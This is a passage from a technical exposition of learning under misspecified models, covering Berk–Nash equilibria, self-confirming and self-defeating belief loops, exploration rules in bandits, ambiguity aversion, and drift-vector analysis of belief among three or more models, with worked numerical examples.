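Whether the agent's bet settles depends on the payoffs. Suppose a correct bet on any colour pays 1. White wins half the time under both compositions, and no other colour wins more than a third of the time. Betting on white is a *uniformly strict* Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it is the only optimal action under every belief over the best-fitting models. The agent settles on white while its belief about red and blue keeps swinging.

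Now suppose that a correct bet on red or blue pays 2. If the urn has two blue balls, a bet on blue is worth 2/3 on average and a bet on white only 1/2. Betting on blue is therefore a strict Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it is the best bet under one of the best-fitting models. But under the other best-fitting model, red is the best bet. An equilibrium is *uniform* if its action can be justified whichever best-fitting model the agent comes to believe. (When several models make identical predictions about the action, any belief over them can serve as the justification.) No bet meets this condition here, so the agent keeps switching between red and blue. A bet on either color is actually worth 1/3 on average, while a bet on white is worth 2/3.

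Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent, however patient, can settle only on a uniform equilibrium, meaning an action that is optimal under every model tied for the best fit to the outcomes it produces. While the agent repeats an action, the observed frequencies of outcomes fluctuate around the true ones by an amount that shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. The agent's beliefs are so sensitive to accumulated evidence that these shrinking fluctuations make it nearly certain of each tied model again and again. If the action is not optimal under one of those models, the agent will eventually stop taking it.

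An agent may play an action almost all the time without ever settling on it. In one example, customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, and a firm can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The firm believes that valuations are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 (the low model) or between 2 and 10 (the high model). At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the low model predicts 3/8 and the high model 5/8, so both models fit equally well. The best price is 4 under the low model and 5 under the high model. A price of 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it is not uniform, and the firm never settles on it, though it charges 5 almost all the time.

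If the firm maximises current revenue, it charges 5 while it favours the high model and 4 while it favours the low one. At 5, its belief has no tendency to move toward either model, so the average wait before the firm favours the low model is infinite. At 4, three quarters of customers buy, exactly as the high model predicts, so the firm soon returns to 5. The share of rounds at 5 therefore approaches 100%, although the firm keeps making brief visits to 4. It earns 2.5 per customer at 5 and 3 at 4. Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2026 survey that the frequency of an action can converge even when the agent never stops switching between actions.

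### Endings that a nearby belief will reach

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent settles on a uniformly strict equilibrium with a probability as close to one as desired, provided it starts with enough of its belief close to the models that best fit the equilibrium action. They call an action with this property uniformly stable, and prove that only uniformly strict equilibria have it.

The argument also works for a patient agent. When its belief is concentrated on the best-fitting models, no other action can be worth much more than its value under whichever of those models favours it most. That value is below the equilibrium action's, so the agent has no reason to experiment. Repeating the equilibrium action produces data that tend to strengthen the belief, and if the belief starts out strong enough, a run of misleading data is unlikely ever to undo it.

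Both endings of the gambler's two-model problem are uniformly strict, because each machine has only one best-fitting model. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't cover the normally distributed rewards of the main example, but a direct calculation shows that both endings are still uniformly stable. It also shows how close to certainty a belief must be to be likely to last. In the scaled-down version, with drifts of 0.012 and −0.004 and a step variance of 0.04, a greedy agent with log-odds of L in favour of γ has a chance of about e^(−0.2L) of ever returning to even belief. If the log-odds of L favour ν instead, the chance is about e^(−0.6L). For this chance to be as low as 5%, the agent needs odds of about 150 to one in favour of ν, but about three million to one in favour of γ. An agent that is 99% sure of γ still has about a 40% chance of returning to even belief.

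### Endings that are possible from every starting belief

An agent that starts far from an equilibrium may never come near it. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. A boom is worth 1 under floating and 1.5 under a peg, but a peg also risks a speculative attack, which brings a loss of 1. The true chance of an attack is 10%, and pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But a bank that is sufficiently sure the chance is 90% will float forever, however patient it is, because floating provides no evidence about attacks on a peg.

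The two-model loop avoids this problem because each action provides evidence about both models. Fudenberg and colleagues identify three other kinds of setting in which the agent has a positive probability of settling into certain equilibria from any starting belief that rules out none of its models.

When an agent believes that its action has no effect on the outcome, it can settle on any uniformly strict equilibrium, because any action can produce a run of outcomes that makes the equilibrium action look best. For example, a seller and a competitor each choose an output of 1 or 2. The competitor sees the seller's choice first, and produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produces 1, but only 1/3 if the seller produces 2. The seller doesn't know that the competitor reacts. When it produces 1, it usually sees high output from the competitor and concludes that there is no room to expand.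 When it produces 2, it usually sees low output and keeps producing 2. Both choices are uniformly strict equilibria, so the seller can end at either, even though with the payoffs in this example it earns about 2.33 per round at high output and 1.83 at low output.

The same can hold when the agent thinks that one action reveals nothing about another. Suppose the gambler believes Left and Right each pay with probability 0.3 or 0.6, independently. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, so 0.6 fits best for both machines. If an unlucky run on Right leads her to believe it pays with probability 0.3, she can settle on Left. She can also settle on Right after an unlucky run on Left. Here an equilibrium only has to be strict, provided that the best-fitting models agree about the equilibrium action. That action does not have to be optimal under every belief about the other actions, because the agent's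 beliefs about them stop changing once it stops trying them.

This second result requires a sufficiently patient agent, because an impatient one may never try the equilibrium action. How patient the agent must be depends on its starting belief. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, for any fixed discount factor, the agent never tries the risky action if its starting belief in the favourable model is low enough.

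Even a very patient agent can abandon the best action if its models are misspecified. Suppose the gambler considers 0.55 and 0.6 possible for Left, and 0.45 and 0.95 possible for Right. The true values are still 0.5 for Left and 0.7 for Right. For Right, 0.45 fits the data better than 0.95, but 0.45 is lower than both values she considers possible for Left. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent plays such an action only finitely often, however patient it is. The gambler therefore gives up on Right, although it is better and she initially thought it might be. If her set of models were correctly specified, her chance of settling on a wrong action would shrink to zero as her patience increased.

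The remaining case concerns problems with a natural order, in which better outcomes favour higher actions. The highest and lowest actions then each have a positive probability of lasting, whatever the starting belief, if they are uniform and strict equilibria. For example, a worker chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. Effort a earns her a if she succeeds and costs a/2 either way. She believes that the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, all shifted by an unknown level of skill between −1/4 and 1/4, so she underestimates how much effort matters. At an effort of 0, she succeeds one time in twelve and infers the lowest possible skill, which makes any effort look wasteful. At an effort of 2, she infers high skill and keeps working. An effort of 2 is in fact better, earning an average of 0.8 per round. Her models are misspecified, but at either of these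 efforts one of them predicts her success rate exactly, so she sees no sign of the error.

### The overconfident worker

A loop can also run through a continuous family of models and have only one ending. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack studied this in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), in which an agent overestimates its own ability and learns about something else. Esponda and Pouzo give a simple special case in their survey. A worker with ability α* who chooses effort a produces (α* + a)θ* on average, where θ* is the return to effort. The worker is certain that ability is α, which is too high, and learns only about the return. At effort a, the best-fitting return is

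θ = θ*(α* + a)/(α + a),

which is always below the true one.

Suppose true ability is 1, the worker believes it is 2, and the true return is 2. Let effort a reduce the payoff by a²/2, so that the best effort equals the believed return. The worker starts with a correct estimate of the return and so chooses the best effort, then works at each effort level long enough to measure average output before revising that estimate.

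| Effort | Expected output | Actual output | Revised return | Reward lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 5 | 1.43 | 0.125 |
| 1.43 | 4.90 | 4.86 | 1.417 | 0.163 |
| 1.414 (the limit) | 4.83 | 4.83 | 1.414 | 0.172 |

The worker blames disappointing output on a low return, so each revision cuts effort further below its best level. Lower effort makes the estimate of the return worse, because the worker's exaggerated ability then accounts for a larger share of expected output. The process stops at an effort of √2, where expected and actual output agree. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, but the worker's belief settles here, unlike in the self-defeating regime.

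The worker's effort settles at the same level wherever it starts. From zero, the same revisions raise effort to 1, then 1.33, then 1.4, so each upward revision helps. Near the limit, a change in effort alters the next choice by only about 17% as much, so the feedback dies out. With other costs, effort can react more strongly to belief and may have several levels at which it could settle. Esponda and Pouzo note that there is only one such level if marginal cost is a convex function of effort.

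### Convergence theorems and the jump between actions

Smooth adjustment also helps in proving that beliefs converge. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) gives general results for finitely many models, and Esponda and Pouzo's survey summarises them. The method is to raise the posterior odds against a model to a small power q and show that the result does not increase on average. The earlier proof of lock-in used the quantity U in the same way. The method needs a slightly stronger condition than a smaller KL divergence, but for a given action, a model with a strictly smaller divergence always satisfies that condition for some q.

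Their global theorem eliminates any model that fits worse than another under every action the agent might choose. Each elimination narrows the agent's possible beliefs and actions, which may eliminate more models. Belief converges to the set that remains. The theorem requires the agent's action to change continuously with its belief, so it does not cover a greedy agent in an ordinary bandit. Such an agent has finitely many actions and must jump from one to another at some belief. In the main example, it jumps at a belief of one half.

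The local theorems concern beliefs that start close to certainty, and they require continuity only near certainty. They can apply to bandits because an agent that is nearly certain of one model usually keeps choosing the same action. Thompson sampling is continuous everywhere, since its action probabilities change smoothly with belief. Even with continuity, however, elimination would not determine which belief lasts in a self-confirming loop, because each model fits better under one of the two actions and so neither is eliminated.

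Continuous choices can cause failures of their own. In an example from the survey, an agent learning about its ability θ chooses an effort a and succeeds with probability aθ plus a base rate. It works less as it becomes more certain, because it has less to learn. Suppose its ability is 0.2, but it knows only that the value is either 0.2 or 0.4, and it believes the base rate is 0.30 when it is actually 0.31. When effort is high, the evidence favours the true ability. As the agent becomes nearly certain of it, effort falls below 0.1, and the extra successes from the higher base rate then fit an ability of 0.4 better. The agent's belief therefore can't settle on the true ability. Frick and colleagues show that in such problems it converges to the highest possible ability, whatever the true ability is and however small the error in the base rate.

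### When many models fit equally well

Self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium allow any belief that puts all its weight on the best-fitting models. Jin shows that Bayesian updating rules out some of these beliefs when there is a continuum of models and the prior is smooth and positive everywhere. The argument depends on how many models near each best-fitting model fit almost as well, so it does not apply to a choice between two isolated models such as ν and γ.

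Jin's main example is the worker with a stalled career. Her ability q and her circumstances c each lie between 0 and 1, and she receives two signals with averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known threshold. Both signals actually average zero. With normal noise of variance 1, the KL divergence is

K = q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²]/2.

This is zero if q = 0, whatever her circumstances. Jin calls this explanation self-blame. The quantity is also zero if q and c both equal d, so that circumstances exactly cancel real ability. In the square of possible models, the first explanation is a line and the second is a single point.

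After t observations, models with a divergence much above 1/t have lost almost all their probability. This leaves a strip around the line with width proportional to 1/√t, and a disc around the point with radius proportional to 1/√t and therefore area proportional to 1/t. The odds in favour of self-blame therefore grow in proportion to √t, or by a factor of about 100 over 10,000 observations. This growth continues without limit, but it is slower than the exponential growth that occurs when one model fits strictly better.

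Jin calls an action a *singular equilibrium* if it is optimal under some belief over the best-fitting models that this process selects. This definition rules out some self-confirming beliefs, as Jin shows by letting the worker move to a new job at a cost of 0.05. The worker thinks the threshold is 0.6 in the old job and 0.4 in the new one, but output averages zero in both. Once she has moved, she can believe that her ability and circumstances are both exactly 0.4. That belief explains her new results perfectly and implies that she would earn −0.08 in the old job, compared with −0.05 in the new one after the moving cost. Moving is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium. But the data from the new job also favour self-blame, under which she expects 0 in the old job and −0.05 in the new one, so moving is not a singular equilibrium. Jin proves that an agent can settle only on singular equilibria.

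The worker does not always settle on the simpler explanation. Jin also considers signals in which the differences c − d and q − c are raised to a power k. When k is 3 or more, small departures from the two coincidences hardly affect the predictions, so many models near the point where both hold fit almost perfectly. This outweighs the need for an extra coincidence, and the worker comes to blame her circumstances. At k = 3, the odds in favor of that explanation grow only like the sixth root of the number of observations t, so a million observations improve them by a factor of only about ten. Jin also adds a third signal whose average is zero or negative in all the worker's models. If its true average is even slightly above zero, this tiny misspecification requires one of the coincidences to hold more exactly, and the worker comes to blame herself instead.

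Selection by simplicity can also rule out the best action. In another of Jin's examples, an agent makes several decisions correctly but underestimates its own ability. It observes that small changes to its decisions would not affect its output, as happens at an optimum. This could be because every decision is exactly right, which requires a separate coincidence for each decision, or because mistakes don't reduce output, which requires only one coincidence. With three or more decisions, the agent comes to believe that mistakes don't reduce output and switches to an effortless default. Its output is still at least as high as it thought possible, so it has no reason to switch back.

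In problems with no singular equilibrium, the agent never settles, even if one of its models is true. Jin shows this by changing the worker's alternative to a management job in which she thinks ability is a handicap. In her current job she gradually comes to believe that she has no ability, so management looks attractive and she switches. She then learns her true ability and circumstances from her results as a manager, and goes back. Her stays in the old job can be very long, because the evidence for self-blame grows only like √t in that job, while the evidence against it grows exponentially in management. This is consistent with Easley and Kiefer's result that a correctly specified agent's belief settles except in cases to which its prior gives zero probability. The truth here is such a case, because it is a single point in a continuum.

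## How the choice rule and exploration change the outcome

Changing the choice rule leaves the evidence drifts alone and alters only the weight that each one gets. Dai and colleagues write the average change in log-odds as

p(π)Δ1 + [1 − p(π)]Δ2,

where p(π) is the chance of playing action 1 when belief in ν is π. Under Thompson sampling, p(π) is simply π. In the main example, where the drifts are 1.2 and −0.4, the evidence balances under any rule when the agent plays action 1 a quarter of the time, but the belief at which it does so can be different.

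### Four choice rules

Dai and colleagues give formulas for three alternatives to Thompson sampling. A greedy agent switches from action 2 to action 1 at a cutoff belief, which is 0.5 in the main example. A majority-vote agent draws k models from its posterior and plays the action that is best under most of them. When k = 3, p(π) is 3π² − 2π³. An ε-greedy agent chooses an action at random with probability ε and is otherwise greedy, so it plays action 1 with probability 1 − ε/2 above the cutoff and ε/2 below it.

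The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies the earlier small-step approximation to the scaled-down example, where all averages are a tenth as large.

| Rule | Chance of action 1 | Belief at which the average evidence changes direction | Chance that ν wins from even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | π | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Majority of three draws | 3π² − 2π³ | 0.33 | 0.76 |
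| Greedy | 1 above 0.5, 0 below | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 above 0.5, 0.05 below | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Different choice rules can push the same belief in opposite directions. At a belief of 0.4, a Thompson sampler plays action 1 often enough for the evidence to favour ν, while a greedy agent plays only action 2 and its belief drifts towards γ. The chance that the agent settles on ν still hardly differs between the rules, because noise moves belief more than the drift does in the middle range of beliefs, and outside that range the first three rules lead to almost the same behaviour.

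The greedy cutoff depends on the rewards the models predict, while the Thompson sampling threshold depends only on the drifts. For the gambler with two slot machines, the greedy cutoff is a belief of 0.5 in model A, and the Thompson threshold is about 0.60. If her belief is 0.55, the greedy rule tends to lead her to the worse machine and Thompson sampling to the better one.

In the self-defeating regime, changing the choice rule often doesn't change the average reward. As long as belief keeps returning to the middle range, the drifts alone determine how often the agent plays each action. In the earlier example, a greedy agent and a Thompson sampler both play action 1 in 75% of rounds, so they have the same regret.

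### How much exploration breaks a loop

Dai and colleagues say that a self-confirming loop pushes belief towards the extremes under any rule that always gives both actions some chance. This is true of Thompson sampling, where exploration fades as the agent becomes certain, but not always of the ε-greedy rule, where exploration never fades. They acknowledge elsewhere that changing the rule may change the long-run behaviour. They do not work out how much exploration it takes for their claim to fail, but the amount can be derived from the drifts.

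In the main example, an ε-greedy agent that is nearly certain of γ plays action 1 in a share ε/2 of rounds. Its log-odds change on average by

(ε/2)(1.2) − (1 − ε/2)(0.4) = 0.8ε − 0.4

per round. This is negative until ε reaches 0.5, so belief in γ can last until the agent chooses at random more than half the time. At that point the share of exploratory plays of action 1, ε/2, exceeds the threshold belief of 0.25. With ε = 0.1, an agent stuck on γ tries the better action once every twenty rounds forever, and its log-odds still move towards γ by 0.32 per round. The gambler who has settled on Left would need an ε of about 0.8.

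Less exploration can still raise the chance that ν wins. In the scaled-down version, that chance, starting from even belief, rises from 0.75 with no exploration to 0.78 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε = 0.4. But the forced plays also add regret, because an agent that has settled on ν must keep playing the worse action. In this approximation, the two effects cancel exactly for every ε from 0 to 0.5, so permanent exploration makes agents' results more equal but leaves average long-run regret at 0.01 per round. Above 0.5, regret rises.

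Temporary exploration does better here. In the unscaled example, an agent that chooses at random for its first hundred rounds gains an average of 40 in log-odds for ν, with a standard deviation of about 22. There is about a 97% chance that it then favours ν, usually by enough to stay with ν. It loses 20 in reward over the hundred rounds, as much as it would lose in fifty rounds stuck on action 2.

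This works only because ν happens to fit better when the agent plays both actions equally often. In the earlier example with drifts of 0.002 and −0.006, action 1 gives twice the reward of action 2, but γ fits better under an even mix, and action 2 is the best choice under γ. A greedy agent that starts with equal belief in both models still has a 25% chance of settling on the better action. If it explores at random more than half the time, it is certain to end up believing γ. Exploration would favour ν only if action 1 made up more than 75% of the plays.

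Suppose that exploratory plays choose action 1 with probability q instead of one half. The ending at γ disappears when εq exceeds the threshold belief, and the ending at ν disappears when ε(1 − q) exceeds one minus that threshold. Exploration therefore removes an ending only if it is frequent enough to reverse the average evidence. The model that fits better under the resulting mix of actions then wins, so someone who chooses the mix can unknowingly determine which model that is.

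Exploration at these rates would be hard to justify in many applications. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploring can be wasteful or risky for the current user, while most of the benefit goes to later users. Exploration also makes systems harder to build, and a platform cannot force its users to try products they would not choose.

Dai and colleagues classify where belief ends up, whereas they say that recent machine-learning researchers studying misspecified bandits have mainly looked for bounds on worst-case regret. They cite a 2024 paper in which Fan and Glynn found that bandit algorithms optimised for a particular setting are fragile even under slight misspecification. The 2025 results of Slivkins and colleagues do not cover misspecified bandits, because they assume that the true model is among the candidates.

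### Why a little exploration is enough for a decoy

A decoy is much easier to escape, because the data from its recommended action never support it. In the earlier example, each play of action 2 raises the log-odds of the truth by 0.125 on average, and playing action 1 never lowers them. Any fixed rate of exploration, however low, will eventually expose the decoy.

An agent that is 95% sure of the decoy needs about twenty plays of action 2, on average, before the greedy rule favours that action. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 400 rounds. Exploration can fade over time and still work, provided that the expected number of exploratory plays grows without limit. Twenty plays take a little over 400 rounds if ε in round t is 1/√t, but more than 10¹⁷ rounds if it is 1/t.

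Thompson sampling needs no added exploration here. An agent that gives the truth a probability of 5% plays action 2 in one round out of twenty on average. Its belief does not change between those rounds, so it will certainly play action 2 again. It therefore plays action 2 infinitely often and learns the truth. In a self-confirming loop, by contrast, the agent would grow more confident in the wrong model between those rounds.

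### When patience keeps an agent from settling

Patience also leads agents to explore. This generally helps when their set of models is correct, but Fudenberg and colleagues (2017) study a seller who does worse because she is patient. She has two models of demand and chooses among three prices.

| Price | Profit under the low-price model | Profit under the high-price model | True average profit |
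|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

The high and low prices form a self-defeating pair because charging either one produces data that favour the other price's model. At the high price, for example, the true profit of −1.3 is closer to the low-price model's prediction of −3 than to the high-price model's prediction of 1. Data from the middle price don't help distinguish between the models.

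A seller who cares only about current profit charges the middle price whenever she gives each model a probability between one quarter and three quarters. If she starts outside that range, the evidence pushes her belief back until it reaches the edge. She then charges the middle price forever. (Fudenberg and colleagues state that her belief converges to one half, but their own analysis implies that it stops wherever the middle price first becomes optimal. If she starts at 90%, it stops at 75%.)

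A seller who is patient enough never charges the middle price. When she considers the two models equally likely, she expects to lose 1 per period by charging the high or low price, but she also expects to discover which model is right and earn 1 per period from then on. She never does, because neither model is right. Fudenberg and colleagues find that her belief never settles if her discount rate is below 6/σ², where σ² is the variance of profits. Noisier profits lower this cutoff, because she then expects to learn less from each experiment.

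The middle price is in fact the best of the three. The seller loses 0.3 per period if she is impatient and 1.3 if she is patient. If one of her models were true, enough patience would instead guarantee that she ended up with the best price.

Patience does not remove a self-confirming loop either. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if every action that ever looks best in the short run is informative, the possible long-run outcomes are the same however patient the agent is. Both actions in the main example are informative, so in a continuous-time version even an extremely patient agent can settle on γ. Once the agent is nearly certain of γ, it expects to learn little more.

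### Aversion to untested actions

An agent may dislike not knowing an action's true odds, apart from any dislike of risk. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, show that it lets more actions last. They use a criterion from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, which gives action a the value

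φ⁻¹(Σ μ(m)φ(R(a, m))),

where μ(m) is the agent's probability for model m and R(a, m) is the average reward of action a under that model. If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected reward. If φ curves downwards, an action loses value when the models disagree about its average reward.

After an agent has repeated an action for long enough, all the models it still considers possible predict the same average reward for that action, so ambiguity aversion does not affect the action's value. The values of untested actions fall as aversion increases. Any action optimal for a less averse agent is therefore still optimal for a more averse one with the same belief, and other actions may become optimal too. This argument requires the agent to observe its own payoffs. Aversion has no effect if the agent receives the same information whatever it does, because it then learns the average reward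 of every action.

In one of their games, each of two players can stop and take 1 for certain, or continue. If both continue, they choose heads or tails, and the winner gets 4 and the loser nothing. A player who always stops learns nothing about how others would choose. Suppose she thinks that either all her potential opponents would choose heads or all would choose tails, and that the two are equally likely. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, continuing is worth 2 to her, so she continues. With φ(x) = x^(1/α), continuing is worth 4/2^α, which falls to 1 when α reaches 2. If α is 2 or more, she may stop forever.

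Under the same criterion, a decoy needs less probability to keep the agent from the better action. In the example with true averages of 0.5 and 0.8, a neutral greedy agent avoids action 2 only if it gives the decoy a probability of at least 0.6. If φ(x) = −e^(−10x), about 0.13 is enough. In the extreme case, the agent judges each action by the worst model it still considers possible, so any positive probability for the decoy keeps it on action 1.

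*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) argues that ambiguity aversion can also make bad long-run outcomes more likely without adding any new ones. An agent that learns only from its payoffs can learn something only from actions whose average payoffs are uncertain, and an ambiguity-averse agent avoids those actions. The paper describes an urn in which one third of the balls are black and the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on a colour and learns only whether it won.

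Suppose half the balls are in fact green. Black and green are the only bets that can last, whatever the agent's attitude to ambiguity. An ambiguity-neutral agent with no reason to prefer green to yellow expects each colour to win a third of the time, so it expects to lose nothing by trying green and may discover a better bet. An ambiguity-averse agent values green at less than a third and is more likely to keep betting on black, so it learns nothing about the other two colours. Battigalli and colleagues call this a "certainty trap".

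The effect is less clear in a misspecified loop. The main example does not change, because each action is worth 1 under one model and −1 under the other, so the greedy cutoff stays at 0.5. The gambler may do better. If she judges each machine by its worst case, she assumes Left pays with probability 0.3 and Right with probability 0.4, so she always pulls Right, the better machine.

### Choosing the action on which the models differ most

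An agent could instead choose the action for which its models' predictions are furthest apart. If one of the models is true, this is a good way to find it, and the agent learns faster when the gap between predictions is wider. In the decoy example, the agent would choose action 2, the only action whose results can distinguish the two models.

When every model is wrong, a wide gap between their predictions no longer guarantees that the evidence favors the more useful model. The gap affects only the size of the drift, and the direction depends on whether the truth is above or below the midpoint of the predictions. An example in Fudenberg and colleagues' 2017 paper illustrates this.

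| Action | First model's prediction | Second model's prediction | True average | Drift towards the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −7.5 |

The two models' predictions differ by the same amount for actions 2 and 3, and the agent has no basis for choosing between these actions in advance. Yet data from action 2 favour the first model, and data from action 3 favour the second. If the agent could test only these two actions, its conclusion would depend on which one it picked. The strategy happens to work when all four actions are available, because the predictions differ most for actions 1 and 4, and data from both favour the first model, which leads the agent to the correct choice, action 1.

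An action that the agent would never choose for its reward can also decide the outcome. Suppose the main example had a third action, for which ν predicts −3 and γ predicts −7, while the true average is −6. The predictions differ by 4, twice as much as for the other actions, so an agent that looks for disagreement between the models would test this one. Each test would move the log-odds by 4 towards γ on average. After ten tests the agent would be almost certain of γ, and it would probably then choose action 2 permanently and lose 0.4 per round. If the true average were −4 instead, the same tests would make it almost certain of ν. Neither result shows whether action 1 has a higher average reward than action 2.

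The strategy also fails for the gambler. Her models differ by 0.3 on Left and only 0.1 on Right, so she would test Left, and the results would favour the model that leads her to play the worse machine. She would need only about fifty pulls of each machine to separate their true payout rates, 0.5 and 0.7, by two standard errors. She could then compare the two rates directly, without deciding which model is closer to the truth.

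## Loops among three or more models

With two models, the signs of the two evidence drifts determine what kind of loop the agent is in. A third model allows new long-run outcomes. For example, the agent may permanently abandon one model, and its belief may then fluctuate forever between the other two. Dai and colleagues extend their analysis of Thompson sampling to any finite set of models and give tests that identify some of the possible outcomes.

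### Drift vectors

An agent with M models needs M − 1 log-odds to describe its belief. One model serves as the reference, and each of the others has a log-odds against it. The *drift vector* of an action lists the average change in each of these log-odds when the agent plays that action. As before, each entry is a difference between two KL divergences: the reference model's minus the other model's. If dⱼ is the drift vector of the action that model j recommends, and πⱼ is the agent's belief in model j, the average drift is

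π₁d₁ + π₂d₂ + … + π_M d_M.

Suppose there are three models and three actions. Each model predicts an average reward of 1 for the action it recommends and −1 for the other two, while the true average is 0.5 for every action. Rewards are normal with variance 1. With model 3 as the reference, the drift vectors are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (−1, −1).

Each play of action 1 raises the log-odds of model 1 against each rival by 1 on average, and does not help to distinguish model 2 from model 3. Actions 2 and 3 have the same effect for models 2 and 3. The average drift is therefore (π₁ − π₃, π₂ − π₃), so the log-odds between any two models change on average by the difference between their current probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, model 1 gains an average of 0.2 per round on model 2 and 0.3 on model 3.

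### When the evidence cannot balance

The *convex hull* of the drift vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. For three models it is usually a triangle with the vectors at its corners. The average drift always lies in the hull, so if zero is outside it, the evidence does not balance at any belief. Dai and colleagues prove that belief must then approach the edge of the set of possible beliefs, where at least one model has zero probability. This happens because every drift vector has a positive component in some common direction. The log-odds move in that direction at no less than a fixed average rate, whatever the agent plays, and this movement eventually exceeds the noise. With two models, the hull is the interval between Δ1 and Δ2, and zero is outside it when both have the same sign, which is uniform dominance.

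An extension of the earlier self-defeating example shows this. That example had the models ν = (1, −1) and γ = (−1, 1), and its two actions had true averages of −0.2 and −0.6. The extension adds a third action with a true average of −1, which both models predict correctly, and a third model that predicts −3, −3 and 2 for the three actions. With the third model as the reference, the drift vectors are (3.2, 3.6), (2.8, 1.6) and (4.5, 4.5). Every entry is positive, so the third model loses to both rivals whatever the agent plays. Once its probability is negligible, belief fluctuates between ν and γ as before.

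A model's probability can also fall to zero when no single rival beats it under every action. If the drift vectors are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1), model 1 does worse than model 3 under action 2, and model 2 does worse than model 3 under action 1. But the sum of their log-odds against model 3 rises by at least 1 per round on average, so model 3's probability still falls to zero.

### Pushed away from balance or pulled back

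In the main three-model example, zero is inside the triangle, and the evidence balances when each model has a probability of one third. To find out what happens near that point, Dai and colleagues write the average drift as

G(π − π*),

where π and π* list the current and balancing probabilities of every model except the reference. The columns of the matrix G are the other drift vectors minus the reference model's. Here they are d₁ − d₃ = (2, 1) and d₂ − d₃ = (1, 2), so the rows of G are also (2, 1) and (1, 2). (The proof in their appendix leaves out the subtraction, which would give the wrong average drift.)

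A shift in belief changes the mix of actions and therefore the evidence. If the symmetric part of G, (G + Gᵀ)/2, has only positive eigenvalues, then for a shift in any direction the new evidence favours, on balance, the models that gained belief, which pushes belief away from the balance point. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the new evidence pulls belief back. With two models, G is the single number Δ1 − Δ2, which is positive in the self-confirming regime and negative in the self-defeating one. Choosing a different reference model can change the size of the eigenvalues but not their signs.

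In the example the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the loop is self-confirming. An agent that is nearly certain of one model plays that model's action, and the model gains 1 per round on each rival. The agent therefore settles on one of the three models, and each is equally likely if they start with equal probabilities. Adding 0.2 to the true average of action 1, and to all three models' predictions for it, would leave the drifts unchanged. Action 1 would be the best action, but two thirds of agents would settle on one of the other actions and average 0.2 less per round than they would with action 1.

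If the true averages are −0.5 instead of 0.5, all the drift vectors reverse and the eigenvalues become −3 and −1. On average, the evidence now counts against whichever model is most probable, so belief fluctuates among all three models forever. In the long run, the agent plays each action a third of the time, and at that mix the evidence favors no model on average.

Dai and colleagues swap the two labels in their three-model illustration, calling belief "self-confirming" when it is pulled back to the balance point and "self-defeating" when it is pushed away. This usage contradicts their two-model theorems and their summary of the general case. This section keeps the two-model meanings of both labels.

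Their matrix theorem also requires the random steps in the log-odds to be small compared with the drift, and in this example they are far too large. The average squared length of a step would have to be below about 0.1, but it is 10 when the agent plays action 3. Dividing all the averages by ten would not help, because the drift and the squared steps would shrink by about the same factor. The example would meet the requirement if the true averages stayed at 0.5 and the models' predictions shrank to ±0.01, because the models would then differ from each other far less than from the truth.

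The conclusions about the example still hold without this theorem. Lock-in follows from the two-model argument, and another theorem in the paper covers the reversed version. That theorem requires the average drift to point back towards the balance point from everywhere else, and it allows steps of any size as long as their average squared length is bounded.

### Elimination in stages

Once a model has lost nearly all its probability, the agent almost never plays that model's action unless it is also a surviving model's action. Dai and colleagues show that the agent's beliefs then change almost as if it had started with only the surviving models. The same tests therefore apply to the smaller set and may rule out another model. One elimination can lead to another because a surviving model may have depended on data from an action that the agent has almost stopped playing.

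Chance can determine which models are eliminated and whether belief ever settles, as in the following example.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's prediction | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Model 2's prediction | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Model 3's prediction | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| True average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drift vector (model 3 as reference) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (−1, −1) |

If the agent becomes nearly certain of model 3, it plays action 3, and model 3 gains 1 per round on both rivals. The agent can therefore lock in on action 3, the best of the three. If model 3 instead loses most of its probability, the agent plays actions 1 and 2, which both give strong evidence against model 3. Models 1 and 2 then form a self-defeating pair, because each play of either model's action favours the other model by 1. The agent switches between actions 1 and 2 forever and loses 0.5 per round.

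The matrix test cannot classify this example. The evidence balances at probabilities of 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, but the eigenvalues there are 7 and −1, so belief moves away from the balance point in one direction and back toward it in another. Examining the smaller sets of models reveals both outcomes.

### Survivors that keep changing

Dai and colleagues state that when all the eigenvalues are positive and the noise is small enough, belief converges to a particular set of surviving models, which may depend on chance. Their proof shows only that at least one model always has a probability close to zero in the long run, though which model that is can keep changing.

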